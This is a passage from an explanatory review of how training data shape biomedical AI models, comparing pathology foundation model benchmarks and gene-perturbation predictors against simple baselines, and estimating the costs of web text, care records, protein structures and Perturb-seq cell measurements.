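Care records have the same weakness. Someone who never sees a doctor has an empty record, which looks like perfect health. Where hospitals choose codes partly for billing, as Hudson notes, a model learns to predict the code rather than the disease. Testing it on more records from the same hospitals won't expose the problem, because the model's answers are checked against codes chosen the same way. Larger collections reduce random error but don't fix these problems, so a model trained on far more records could reproduce them with more confidence.

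Shmatko and colleagues also had Delphi-2M generate artificial medical histories and trained a second model on those alone. The second model scored 0.74, nearly as high as the original. Artificial records could help protect patients' privacy, but they would also carry over whatever the original model had learned from missing files, and a user who received only the artificial records could not trace it.

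### What a dataset needs to record

A user can detect many of these faults if the dataset includes the right details. These details are easy to record when the measurements are made, but most are impossible to reconstruct years later.

| Possible fault | Details that expose it | What a user can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Tests run under different conditions | Protein variant, cell type, substrate and its concentration, temperature, acidity | Pool only matching tests, or convert them to one scale |
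| Copied results | The original source of each value | Remove the copies |
| Batch effects | Plate, date, machine, site and the sample's time in storage | Check that patients and healthy people shared plates |
| Related cells | A barcode for each clone, or cells from a separate infection | Compare halves that share no clone |
| Different instruments | The system, its version and any rescaling | Keep the systems apart, or test a sample of people on both |
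| Blank values | The detection limit, and a reason for each blank | Treat "too low to detect" differently from "never tested" |
| Unrepresentative people | Who was eligible, who agreed, and which records cover which years | Compare disease rates with national figures |

The dataset should also include the raw repeat readings, because nobody can calculate a noise ceiling from an average alone. The repeats should come from different plates or days. Otherwise they will share errors, and comparing them won't reveal those errors.

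The public database ChEMBL lists the organism, tissue, cell type and kind of test, and its later versions have a standard field for protein variants. But its common potency scale treats several kinds of measurement as interchangeable and ignores the experimental conditions, according to *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (2026), a project to restore those conditions to BindingDB, a similar database.

Complete fields don't guarantee good data either. Landrum and Riniker found that Ki values were about as noisy as IC50s, though they had expected Ki values to agree better because Ki shouldn't depend on the substrate. Requiring the recorded conditions to match didn't improve agreement. Much of the disagreement came from 32 assays of one human enzyme, carbonic anhydrase I, all from papers with the same corresponding author. These assays had many compounds in common, and their results sometimes conflicted.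 Nothing in the database distinguished them from sound assays. Landrum and Riniker found the problem by reading the original papers, which didn't contain enough information to explain it, and they eventually removed 239 assays.

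## Whether measured data make better models

Good records help users find a dataset's faults, but they don't guarantee that a model will learn more from it. The fairest way to compare data sources is to give models trained on each the same tests, preferably run by people who didn't build the models. Researchers have done this in pathology, the study of tissue under the microscope, and in predicting how cells respond when a gene is switched off. In pathology, models trained on hospital slides have mostly beaten models trained on captioned pictures, although the top scorer was trained on both. In predicting cell responses, short written descriptions of genes have often been more useful than features learned from millions of measured cells.

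### Hospital slides and captioned pictures

Pathologists diagnose most cancers from thin, stained slices of tissue. A scanner turns each slide into an image that can be 100,000 pixels wide, so software cuts it into small square tiles. A pathology foundation model converts each tile into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that describe its appearance. Researchers then train a much smaller model to predict from those numbers, for example, whether a tumour carries a particular mutation. They train it on slides for which they already know the answer.

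These foundation models learned from very different material. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) lists the training data for several of them. PLIP trained on 208,414 pairs of pathology images and text, mostly from Twitter, where doctors post interesting cases with a comment. BiomedCLIP trained on about 15 million figures and captions from research papers. Both models learned to match the images in a batch with their captions.

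UNI and Virchow2 were trained on scanned hospital slides without any text. Training uses several versions of one tile, cropped and coloured differently, and teaches the model to represent them similarly, so the slides don't need labels.

*Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (Neidlinger, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 of these models on 31 tasks, using 9,528 slides from 6,818 patients in 13 cohorts. The patients had lung, bowel, stomach or breast cancer. Five tasks concerned the form of the tissue, such as telling two types of lung cancer apart, 19 concerned biomarkers, such as mutations that affect the choice of drug, and seven concerned prognosis, such as whether the cancer had spread. The researchers are mostly based in Dresden, and two of them also work for StratifAI, a company there.

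The team trained the small models on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, and tested them on patients from other collections. None of the foundation models had been trained on the test slides, which matters because a model trained on a hospital's slides may do well on that hospital's patients without being any better elsewhere.

The table shows some of the results. The scores are ranking scores of the same kind as Delphi-2M's, so 0.5 is guessing.

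| Model | What it learned from | Amount | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | Captioned images, after training on tiles from slides | 1.17 million pairs, 16 million tiles | 0.71 |
| Virchow2 | Hospital slides | 3.1 million slides | 0.71 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Slides from one US health system | 171,000 slides | 0.69 |
| UNI | Slides from one US hospital group | 100,000 slides | 0.68 |
| Virchow | Slides from one New York cancer hospital | 1.5 million slides | 0.67 |
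| CTransPath | Two public slide collections | 32,000 slides | 0.67 |
| BiomedCLIP | Figures and captions from papers | 15 million pairs | 0.66 |
| PLIP | Images and text, mostly from Twitter | 208,000 pairs | 0.64 |

PLIP came last, and BiomedCLIP was near the bottom. CONCH did significantly better than PLIP on 16 of the 29 yes-or-no tasks and significantly better than BiomedCLIP on 13. Neither model did significantly better than CONCH on any of the 29.

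CONCH is hard to classify by source. Its captioned images came from research papers and teaching material, which makes it similar to BiomedCLIP, but its image encoder was first trained on about 16 million tiles from hospital slides. Virchow2, which used no text, scored 0.709 against CONCH's 0.711. It did significantly better than CONCH on six tasks and significantly worse on five.

Neidlinger and colleagues suggest that training on text as well as images improves a model's image analysis. This is plausible, but their benchmark can't confirm it because the models also differ in size, design and training method. PLIP and BiomedCLIP were trained with text too, yet neither outperformed most of the slide models. BiomedCLIP had about 13 times as many image-caption pairs as CONCH, but many of its figures show things other than stained tissue. Neidlinger and colleagues conclude that careful selection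 and cleaning of the data mattered more than the captions themselves. A cleaner test would be to train one model twice on the same slides, once with captions and once without.

Models seem to learn somewhat different things from the two sources. When the team combined the outputs of CONCH and Virchow2 and trained small models on both, the average score rose to 0.719, and the pair did significantly better than CONCH alone on nine of the 29 tasks. CONCH's lead depended on having plenty of examples. On seven tasks where at most 15% of the training patients had the property, Prov-GigaPath averaged 0.74, Virchow 0.73 and CONCH 0.72.

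Slides can also mislead a model. In one German cohort, 90% of a sample of slides had pen marks on the glass, and some of the models trained only on slides attended to the ink. This did little harm because the marks were equally common on slides with and without the property being predicted. If pathologists had marked only the cancerous slides, a model could have scored well by detecting ink.

### More slides or more kinds of slide

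Virchow was trained on nearly 50 times as many slides as CTransPath but got the same average score. Neidlinger and colleagues conclude from comparisons like this that the diversity of the training data matters more than its volume. They attribute Virchow2's strong results partly to training data that covers about 200 tissue types, compared with 20 to 30 for other models.

Their statistics support this only weakly. They compared the models' scores on each type of task with the number of slides, patients and tissue sites in the training data. Correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.74, but only two were statistically significant. Both were for tasks about the form of the tissue, one with the number of tissue sites (0.74) and the other with the number of patients (0.73). The number of patients is also a measure of data volume, so the results fit a narrower conclusion, that slides from new patients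 and new organs add more than extra slides from the same people. The correlation between models' performance on a cancer and its share of their training data was moderate and could have been due to chance.

In *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models*, Campanella, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared models on slides from routine care at two New York hospital systems. They kept the slides private so that no developer could train on them. They had built two of the models themselves, at Mount Sinai. For detecting disease, mostly cancer, every model scored above 0.9, and one with 22 million parameters did about as well as one with 1.1 billion. The models differed more in predicting lung cancer mutations, where UNI and Prov-GigaPath did best. UNI had trained on about 10,000 lung slides and Prov-GigaPath on about 77,000. The two Mount Sinai models had trained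 on more slides in total than either, but on only about 1,000 lung slides. UNI and Prov-GigaPath are also larger than the Mount Sinai models, so the lung slides may not explain the whole difference.

Karasikov, van Doorn and colleagues at kaiko.ai, a company in Zurich, asked how many slides a good model needs. *Training state-of-the-art pathology foundation models with orders of magnitude less data* (2025) describes their model Midnight-12k, which trained on only 12,000 slides, all from TCGA. The table gives average scores across 13 tests, most of them on single tiles. These scores aren't comparable with those from the Dresden benchmark, which uses different measures.

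| Model | Slides in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of network, untrained | 0 | 0.493 |
| The same kind of network, trained on everyday photographs | 0 | 0.674 |
| Midnight-12k | 12,000 | 0.763 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1 million | 0.766 |
| UNI-2 | 350,000 | 0.776 |
| kaiko's best model | 92,000 | 0.778 |

Midnight-12k almost matched Virchow2 with about 1/258 of the slides. But 12,000 slides is still a lot of data, because each one yields thousands of tiles, and the model processed 384 million tiles during training. The slides also covered 32 types of cancer from many hospitals.

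Kaiko started with a network that Meta had already trained on photographs, largely from the web. On these tests, the untrained network scored 0.493, Meta's network scored 0.674, and the model scored 0.763 after further training on the 12,000 slides. The photographs therefore gave the model a useful start, even though nobody had chosen them with medicine in mind. Photographs alone weren't enough for some tasks. In a test of whether breast cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, Meta's network scored 0.5, the same as guessing, while Midnight-12k scored 0.869. In a test on bowel polyps, however, Meta's network was the second best of all.

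Adding more slides to the 12,000 made little difference. When the team trained a series of smaller models, adding 80,000 slides from a Dutch cancer hospital raised the average score on one group of tests from 0.753 to 0.759. Adding 25,000 slides from another public collection, which come from only 838 donors, lowered it to 0.750. A change to the training method, which pushes the model to describe different tiles differently, had raised the score from 0.704 to 0.754. A comparison between two companies' models may therefore reflect their training methods more than their data.

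These results come from a company testing its own models, mostly on public datasets. But in *Pathology Foundation Models* (2026), Al-Asi, Yilmaz and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic also write that diversity of training data often matters more than volume. They report that CONCH, Virchow2 and a third model, H-Optimus-1, lead across several benchmarks. TCGA covers 32 cancers, but they note that over 80% of its patients are of European ancestry.

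### Predicting an experiment nobody has run

Suppose researchers have switched off 1,000 genes, one at a time, in one type of cell and measured how the activity of every other gene changed. They want a model to predict the effect of switching off a gene they haven't tried. If this worked reliably, a drug company could work out much of Koller's map of causes on a computer and use its laboratory for the most promising experiments.

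To make such a prediction, the model needs some way to relate the new gene to the genes it has seen. The foundation models scGPT and scFoundation were trained on millions of undisturbed cells in the hope that they would learn which genes work together. Another model, GEARS, instead uses the Gene Ontology, a catalogue in which curators record what each gene does, largely from published papers.

*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with deliberately simple baselines. The first test used a screen in which scientists had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other half.

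The baseline added the separate effects of activating each gene. If activating gene A doubles the activity of a third gene and activating gene B quadruples it, these are changes of 1 and 2 on a base-2 logarithmic scale. The baseline therefore predicts that activating both will produce a change of 3, an eightfold rise. It uses no data from the pairs, yet all seven models made substantially larger errors.

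Two genes interact when the effect of perturbing both differs from the sum of their separate effects. The team found 5,035 such effects. None of the models identified them better than a baseline that always predicts no change. For most genes, the predictions of three of the models hardly varied from one perturbation to the next.

In the second test, the models had to predict the effect of switching off a gene that was absent from their training data. One baseline gave the same answer every time, the average result of all the perturbations in the training data. The other was a small linear model:

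Y ≈ G W Pᵀ + b

Y is the table of gene activity to predict, with a row for each measured gene and a column for each switched-off gene. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each switched-off gene. W is a 10-by-10 grid that connects the two, so the fit has to find only 100 numbers. b is the average baseline, which is the whole prediction if W is zero. None of the deep learning models consistently beat either this fitted model or the average baseline.

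The team then took G and P from other sources. With gene features from scGPT or scFoundation, the linear model beat the average but did not consistently beat the version that used only the training data. The version that consistently beat all the others took P from a perturbation screen in a different cell line, so it already had data on how those cells responded to losing the same gene. Its predictions were best for genes that behaved similarly in both lines. Data from a single screen of perturbed cells improved predictions much more than data from millions of unperturbed cells, which had helped only slightly more than random numbers.

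This benchmark used only four datasets, all from laboratory cell lines, but the team asked the models' developers to check its code. When CPA's developers sent a correction, the corrected version did worse. Wong, Hill and Moccia of Pfizer (2025) also found, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms*, that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep learning models.

MedCity News' *The AI Drug Discovery Race Is Heating Up*, an opinion piece by Brinton Bio's founder, Andrew Ryscavage, uses the result to argue more broadly that much of the field has trained models on what disease looks like and not on its mechanism. The perturbation screen's strong results support him. But he groups the published literature with cell images and patient records, and later tests of gene descriptions don't fit that grouping so well.

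### The argument over scoring

The main reply to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues is that the usual scores can make an uninformative prediction look good. Switching off one gene leaves most others nearly unchanged, so predicting the cell's complete gene activity is easy. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026) reports that every model kept a high correlation when predicting complete activity in a genome-wide screen, but scored much lower when predicting the changes.

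Scoring only the changes from untreated cells doesn't fully solve this. Many perturbations slow a cell's growth or stress it, and these effects look alike whichever gene caused them. The average of all perturbations captures this shared response, so it scores well without any information about the particular gene. *Systema* compares each prediction with the other perturbations instead of with untreated cells, so capturing the shared response no longer improves the score. Across ten datasets, its simple averages performed about as well as the established methods.

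Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics*, go further and blame the scoring for most of the negative results. They test each scoring method on two controls, an uninformative prediction such as the average and a stand-in for a very good one. A method that gives the average 0.60 and the very good prediction 0.62 leaves almost no room for an improvement to show. They tested 13 scoring methods on 14 datasets and found that some of the most common ones often failed. On the methods that passed, deep learning models beat the average and the linear baselines, and sometimes even the additive one. Slides from a 2025 workshop at EMBL, where Huber works, show him and Ahlmann-Eltze presenting both *Systema* and the Miller proposal, so the two sides are at least discussing the same evidence.

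Choosing a score after seeing the results is risky, and scoring software can also give misleading results. *A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, 2026) identifies a fault in a common way of using cell-eval, the evaluation tool whose limits Huang had already questioned. Many models predict one activity profile for each perturbation, but the statistical test expects many cells. Researchers usually copy the profile many times, and the test then treats the copies as independent evidence.

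Panagopoulos and colleagues calculate that comparing 100 copies with 100 untreated cells multiplies the test statistic by about 7.6. A statistic of 0.5, well within chance, becomes 3.8, which looks like a near-certain effect. Across 621 million combinations of perturbation and gene, 67% of the predicted changes counted as statistically significant, including many tiny ones. Changing the number of genes included could completely change the ranking on one popular score, and it changed the winner in 87% of comparisons.

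*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a review from April 2026, concludes that "the jury is still out" and that researchers should choose a score to suit the intended use. A company looking for genes that reverse a disease pattern mainly needs the right genes at the top of a list and may not care whether the model predicts the size of every change accurately.

### Models trained on perturbations

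Newer models train on far more perturbation data. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research centre in California, trained its model State on about 170 million undisturbed cells and more than 100 million perturbed ones from about 70 settings, according to Deep Phenotype. The institute reports that State was 50% better than existing models at distinguishing the effects of different perturbations in the Tahoe-100M drug data. It also says that, as far as it knows, State is the first model to beat simple linear baselines consistently.

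State mostly addresses a different problem from the one Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues set. It predicts how a new type of cell will respond to a perturbation that researchers have already tried in other cells. GenBio AI, a California company that makes its own foundation models, tested State against an ordinary small neural network. In *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (2026), Cole, Huizing and colleagues report that the small network did as well as State or up to 64% better in three of six comparisons. Replacing the descriptions of each gene with a bare label hardly changed the small network's results. Information about what a gene does apparently adds little when a model has already been trained on the same perturbation in other cells.

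Arc also runs the Virtual Cell Challenge, a public contest to predict the effects of switching off genes. The dataset for the first contest, in 2025, covers about 300 perturbations in 300,000 human embryonic stem cells, so it tests models on new genes in a single kind of cell. *AmbiModBench* (2026) notes that the 2026 contest combines several of cell-eval's scores. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) describes an analysis of the challenge data in which the main predictive signal was how strongly cells responded, not which genes changed. A team could therefore improve its score by predicting which perturbations have strong effects, while knowing little about what those effects are.

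Xaira's X-Cell, with up to 4.9 billion parameters, is the largest attempt so far. In the company's preprint, *X-Cell*, Wang, Karimzadeh and colleagues argue that earlier models failed on unfamiliar cells because they relied on observations of undisturbed cells. They report that X-Cell's predictions correlate with measured changes up to five times as strongly as those of the best existing models. Xaira's project page, also titled *X-Cell*, gives a correlation of 0.51 for genes held back from a stem cell screen.

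X-Cell did well on T cells from donors and on the precursors of pigment cells, neither of which was in its training data. This is the best evidence so far that a model can apply what it learns from one human cell type to another. But the training data included resting and stimulated Jurkat cells, a line that came from a T-cell leukaemia, so the model had already trained on cells somewhat similar to the donors' T cells. It also beat every baseline only after adapting to untreated cells of the new type. Shared clones may have inflated the scores, so an outside group should repeat the test with cells from separate infections.

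Like CONCH, X-Cell uses mixed sources. Besides perturbation data, it receives information about each gene from written text, protein sequences, known interactions between proteins, and images of cells. We therefore can't conclude from its success that perturbation data alone are enough.

*Harmonised benchmarking* and Miller's paper suggest that better scoring gives a fuller picture, but *The Delta Gap* (November 2026) still reports that a simple linear model beat every deep variant it tested on a standard screen. Those variants were fairly basic versions of the methods, and X-Cell wasn't among them.

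### Written descriptions against measured cells

*The Delta Gap* also tests what the models lack. The researchers predicted the effect of a new gene by averaging the known effects of the genes most like it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.211 with the measured changes when a model chose the similar genes, and 0.592 when the researchers chose them using the measured changes themselves. Much of the information needed was already in the training data, but the model couldn't tell which known genes the new one resembled.

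Scientists have written for decades about which genes resemble one another. A gene's entry in a public database might list its protein as part of the machinery that makes other proteins, which suggests that losing the gene will affect a cell much as losing other parts of that machinery would. A method called GenePT uses a language model to turn such entries into lists of numbers that a prediction model can compare.

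Cole and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of these sources, testing over 600 models. In their main experiment, they changed only the description of each gene and kept the same prediction method, which averages the effects of the most similar genes in the training data. They used screens of about 2,000 genes in each of four cell lines.

| Where the gene descriptions came from | Example | Rank among the descriptions tested |
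|---|---|---|
| A network of known protein interactions | STRING WaveGC | 1st |
| Text from gene and protein databases | GenePT (NCBI+UniProt) | 3rd |
| Measurements of undisturbed cells | AIDO.Cell 100M, GenBio AI's own model | 13th |
| Measurements of undisturbed cells | scGPT | 14th |

The ten best descriptions all came from prior knowledge, and five of them were versions of GenePT. This result is more credible because it doesn't favour GenBio AI's own cell model. In the K562 leukaemia line, the best description closed 77% of the gap between the average baseline and the estimated noise ceiling. On the older dataset of paired genes, which many earlier benchmarks had used, the team saw no clear benefit from foundation models. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from testing on screens too small to separate good models from bad ones.

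Three other results point the same way:

- Panagopoulos and colleagues compared eight methods on six datasets. The best overall was a random forest, a fairly simple method that combines many decision trees, using features from the Gene Ontology. The same method with features that scFoundation had learned from cells came second.
- The developers of a model called AdaPert report in *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) that a linear model using GenePT reached a correlation of 0.515, against 0.460 for their own model. On the other scores, their model was the best of the deep learning methods.
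- *Towards a knowledge-enhanced single-cell foundation model* (2026) describes scKITE, a cell model that trains on written knowledge about genes as well as on measured cells. It predicted perturbations better than the same model without the written knowledge, which is the kind of controlled comparison that the pathology benchmark lacks.

The useful text came from databases where curators summarise published experiments and usually cite the sources for each entry, so these results don't show that the web is a good source of training data. Protein interaction networks also combine laboratory results with links that software has extracted from papers. The descriptions therefore condense many earlier measurements, including some of perturbations, which may be why they work so well.

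A model that relies on descriptions will probably do worst on the little-studied genes that Koller and Hudson most want to explore, because entries for those genes may have only a line or two, while well-studied genes have long, detailed entries. Leakage is also a risk, since curators may have updated an entry using the same screen that later serves as the test. Reporting scores separately for well-known and obscure genes, and using descriptions written before the screen came out, would show how serious these problems are.

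Descriptions helped less with drugs. On Tahoe-100M, Cole and colleagues found that no description of a drug clearly beat the simple baselines at predicting the size of changes in gene expression. Describing a drug by its known target worked best for predicting which genes would change, but this isn't possible when the target is unknown.

### Matching the data to the task

In both fields, whether data contain information about the question seems to matter more than whether they were written or measured. A slide can show directly whether cancer is present, so slide models detect it well. Measurements of undisturbed cells show which genes are active together, but not what happens when one of them stops working. The most useful data on that came from measuring the loss of the same gene in other cells. Where nobody had done so, a written summary of what the gene does generally worked better than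 features learned from undisturbed cells.

This supports both Koller's preference for perturbation data over descriptive atlases and OpenAI's claim that the literature holds knowledge researchers have yet to exploit. The best systems in both fields combine measured data with text. CONCH learned from slides and captions, X-Cell learned from perturbation data and text, and OpenAI's protein designs relied on both a general-purpose model and specialised ones.

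In pathology, extra slides bring only small gains once a collection covers many patients and organs. Cell models may be at an earlier stage. Xaira reports that X-Cell's training error falls steadily as the model grows from 83 million to 4.9 billion parameters, much as it does for language models. But lower training error doesn't guarantee lower error on new cells. Because the data come from only a few dozen settings, the next large gain may come from testing new kinds of cell rather than adding more data on the same ones.

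Scores also fall as the tasks get closer to what happens to patients. In the Dresden benchmark, the best model averaged 0.77 on the form of the tissue, 0.73 on biomarkers and 0.63 on prognosis. Campanella and colleagues tested whether models could identify which tumours had responded to immunotherapy, using 454 slides from treated lung cancer patients. The best foundation model scored 0.6, barely better than guessing, while other methods that analyse how neighbouring cells are arranged have reached about 0.7. Larger collections of slides haven't solved this problem, and developers may need more slides from patients with recorded responses to treatment.

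## What each kind of data costs

The more directly data come from patients, the more they usually cost. A developer can download a copy of much of the web for free, but a tissue slide from a lung cancer patient with a recorded response to treatment requires a biopsy, a course of treatment, months of follow-up and the patient's consent.

The prices in the table come from different sources. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, estimated the cost of the computer time it used to test filters for web text. The publisher Wiley told investors its income from a licensing deal. UK Biobank announced its access charges and the budget for sequencing its volunteers' genomes. The US team that helps run the Protein Data Bank estimated the cost of a structure. The prices for cells come from *Sequencing Costs*, a blog post in which mathurind, a specialist in perturbation screens,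 compiled manufacturers' prices in 2025 euros.

| Data | Price | Date | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Free from Common Crawl; about $200,000 to test filters | 2024 | Estimated computer time at an assumed $2.50 an hour |
| Licensed academic books | $23 million for one deal | 2024 | Income the seller reported |
| Care records | Free for MIMIC-III; £3,000 to £9,000 for three years' access to UK Biobank | 2021 | Published charges |
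| One genome in a large cohort | £400 | 2019 | Project budget divided by 500,000 volunteers |
| One protein structure | $100,000 | 2017 | Estimate of the average cost of replacing one |
| One cell in a perturbation experiment | €0.04 | 2025 | Sum of manufacturers' prices, without labour |

Web text is cheap because other people have already paid for the writing. Testing the filters for Hugging Face's FineWeb dataset cost little more than a cent per million tokens, because the cost was spread over about 15 trillion tokens. The filters removed spam, duplicates and badly written pages, but they didn't check whether medical claims were true.

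Wiley's deal gave an AI developer access to older academic and professional books, so it doesn't show what a research paper would cost to license. Copying without a licence can cost more than buying one. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles.

UK Biobank charges researchers far less than its data cost to make. Public funders, the Wellcome Trust and four drug companies paid £200 million for the genomes, about £400 each. The sequencing supplies for one genome now cost about €264 on a common high-volume machine and under €100 on a cheaper one, at the prices mathurind lists. The £400 reflects older prices and also covers other work. Protein measurements are harder to price, because the makers of Olink and SomaScan usually quote separately for each study.

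The figure of about $100,000 per protein structure is a rough average. Another structure of a familiar protein with a new compound attached may take days, while a difficult protein can take a team years. At that average, about 200,000 structures would cost $20 billion. This is a rough guide to the cost of AlphaFold's training data, which fill only a few gigabytes. Public funders paid most of that cost over five decades, without AI in mind.

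### Pricing a billion cells

Koller's newsletter estimates that a map of every gene in every type of cell would take 10 million experiments, but it doesn't price them. The cost of the measurements is:

total = conditions × cells per condition × price per cell

In these screens, usually called Perturb-seq, a condition is one gene switched off in one type of cell. Researchers need many cells for each condition because cells differ and the instruments detect only part of the RNA in each. Yao (2023) puts the number at around 100 in *Summary of Scalable genetic screening for regulatory circuits using compressed Perturb seq*. The newsletter Century of Bio's *Genotype-phenotype maps* reports a median of more than 100 in the first genome-wide screen. At 100 cells each, ten million conditions would require a billion cells.

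Measuring a cell's RNA has two main costs. First, a laboratory attaches a chemical tag to each cell's RNA to track which cell each molecule came from. The cheapest kit that mathurind lists costs €40,000 for five million cells, or €0.008 each. Then a sequencing machine decodes short stretches of the tagged RNA, called reads. More reads per cell make it possible to detect genes that are less active. At 50,000 reads per cell, the supplies for a million cells cost a little under €33,000, or about €0.033 each. The total is about €0.041 per cell, so a billion cells would cost about €41 million, including €33 million for sequencing.

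The table applies the same price to other sets of experiments, using 19,400 genes and the 475 cell types in the Tabula Sapiens atlas.

| Genes switched off | Cell types | Conditions | Cells | Cost of supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2 | 38,800 | 3.9 million | €160,000 |
| One at a time | 475 | 9.2 million | 920 million | €38 million |
| In pairs | 2 | 376 million | 38 billion | €1.5 billion |
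| In pairs | 475 | 89 billion | 8.9 trillion | €370 billion |

A complete map of single genes costs less in supplies than many clinical trials, but a complete map of gene pairs would cost more than seven times the annual research budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A sensible programme would measure only the pairs that are expected to interact, because adding up the separate effects of two genes is already a strong baseline for predicting their combined effect.

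The €41 million is sensitive to the price per cell:

- A laboratory that measures only 20,000 cells with a standard kit pays about $2,650, or 13 cents a cell. A billion cells at that price would cost more than $130 million.
- With 10,000 reads per cell instead of 50,000, the total falls to about €15 million.
- mathurind, in *What would it take to sequence 1 trillion cells ?*, designs an experiment on 20 million cells with 5,000 reads each and home-made tags. Sequencing costs about $150,000 and the tags $60,000, or roughly a cent a cell. A billion cells would then cost about $10 million, though the estimate counts little besides the tags and the sequencing.

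These figures leave out labour, and mathurind suggests doubling them for work sent to a contractor. The formula gives about €80,000 for one genome-wide screen in one type of cell, but real experiments have cost far more. Stanford's *An improved, cost-effective and efficient protocol for perturb-seq*, a notice advertising a cheaper method, says that existing screens often cost over $1.5 million. Some of the gap comes from falling prices and from screens that used more cells or more expensive kits, and Stanford has a reason to make the older methods look expensive. But if each type of cell did cost $1.5 million, 475 types would cost about $700 million.

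*AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (朱, 2026), a Chinese news report, says that Alex Rives, head of science at the research institute Biohub, thinks accurate models may need data on billions or even trillions of cells. The blog post on a trillion cells says that even one read per cell would cost over $100 billion, but by its own figures the 40 sets of sequencing supplies needed for a trillion reads would cost less than €1 million in total. At a more useful 5,000 reads per cell, sequencing would cost about $7.5 billion.

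### Costs outside the price per unit

The cost of supplies probably isn't the main obstacle to a map of single genes, at least in cells that grow well in a dish. Many of the 475 cell types don't, and they have to come from people.

The trillion-cell post assumes 20 samples per patient and 5,000 measured cells per sample. Twenty million cells would then need 200 patients, and the tags and sequencing would cost about $1,050 per patient. The biopsies would almost certainly cost more than that, and few people would agree to 20 of them. A surgeon can remove a given piece of tumour only once, and the tagging kits waste much of it. mathurind lists a capture rate of 30% for the Parse Biosciences kits, so measuring 10,000 cells uses up more than 33,000. Researchers usually get brain tissue only after the patient has died, when the disease has run its course.

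Consent is cheapest to obtain at the start. UK Biobank's volunteers agreed to broad use of their data for health research, so researchers don't have to ask them again for each new study. Asking all half a million again would cost £2.5 million even at £5 for each letter and reply, and those who didn't answer would drop out of the data.

Protecting patients' privacy takes continuing work. The staff who prepared MIMIC-III removed names and shifted the dates, and users must take a course and sign an agreement before downloading it. A genome is harder to protect because it can identify a person even without a name attached. UK Biobank now has researchers analyse its data on its own cloud platform and pay for the computing they use, so a team training a large model may spend far more than the access charge.

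Follow-up takes years as well as money. If two people in every thousand develop a disease each year, a study of 54,000 people, the size of UK Biobank's protein pilot, would record about 108 new cases a year, and one of 500,000 would record about 1,000. A larger study collects cases faster, but it still needs ten years of follow-up to show how blood changes ten years before a diagnosis. Hudson adds that instruments may improve before a large study releases its results. Researchers can measure frozen samples again, but each test uses up some of the blood.

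Web data are cheap to obtain but expensive to check. For an audit of four databases by Jones and colleagues, people had to compare 8,765 extracted rows with their source papers. Assuming five minutes a row, that took about 730 hours, which might cost a university €30,000. Checking all 6.3 million of the system's rows at the same speed would take 525,000 hours, or about 300 people working for a year. For the Kaggle stroke table, Gibson's team and the publishers that had to investigate bore the cost.

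### Cheaper ways to measure

Some of the savings have come from chemistry. In the tagging method that mathurind describes, a laboratory spreads cells across a plate with 96 wells, each containing a different short piece of DNA, then mixes the cells and spreads them across another plate. After four rounds, a cell can carry any of 96⁴, or about 85 million, combinations of tags, which is enough to tell 20 million cells apart with few mistakes. The laboratory has to buy only 384 different pieces of DNA.

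Another approach is to measure several perturbations at once. Yao's compressed design switches off several random genes in each cell, or puts several cells into one droplet, and uses statistics to work out which perturbation caused which change. This is similar to testing pooled blood samples for a rare infection. If only 10 of 1,000 perturbations affect a given gene, the number of mixed measurements needed is roughly proportional to 10 × ln 1,000, or about 70, rather than to 1,000. The paper that introduced the design reported the same accuracy as a conventional screen at about a tenth of the cost. The saving shrinks if most perturbations have some effect, or if several perturbations in one cell interfere with each other.

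Laboratories can also skip cells that are unlikely to show an effect. In the first genome-wide screen, only 31% of perturbations changed gene activity significantly, according to Century of Bio. *Genome-wide single-cell perturbation screens with VIPerturb-seq* (Bradu, Blair and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can pick out cells with a visible change before measuring them in detail, and reports a 50-fold gain in throughput. But the method would select fewer examples of perturbations that do nothing, which models also need.

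Robots save the most money when they repeat the same test many times. A machine that costs $1 million a year to run adds $1 to the cost of each test if it does a million tests a year, and $1,000 if it does a thousand. This is one reason Hudson doubts that automated laboratories can supply all the missing data.

Danaher, a life sciences company, plans to open an AI-driven laboratory in early 2027 to design, make and test antibodies. 朱 reports that it may find suitable molecules up to eight times as fast as traditional methods, though nobody has yet shown this in practice. Antibody binding is a good candidate for automation because every design goes through much the same steps. Cell screens are already fast, so speeding them up matters less. *Perturb-Seq*, a page from the sequencing company Illumina, describes a laboratory measuring five million cells in five days. At that rate, a billion cells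 would take under three years.

Models can cut the number of experiments by choosing them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Measure a small first batch and train a model on it.
2. Have the model predict all the untested perturbations, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is.
3. Test those with the most uncertain predictions, while avoiding near-duplicates.
4. Add the results to the training data and repeat.

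In 2023, researchers at Genentech and Stanford tried a version of this with a method called IterPert, which also used existing knowledge about genes. It reached a given accuracy with about a third as many perturbations as other ways of choosing them. They tested it by replaying a finished screen. A laboratory running new experiments would have to wait one to three weeks between batches for cells to grow, and may prefer one large experiment to ten small ones.

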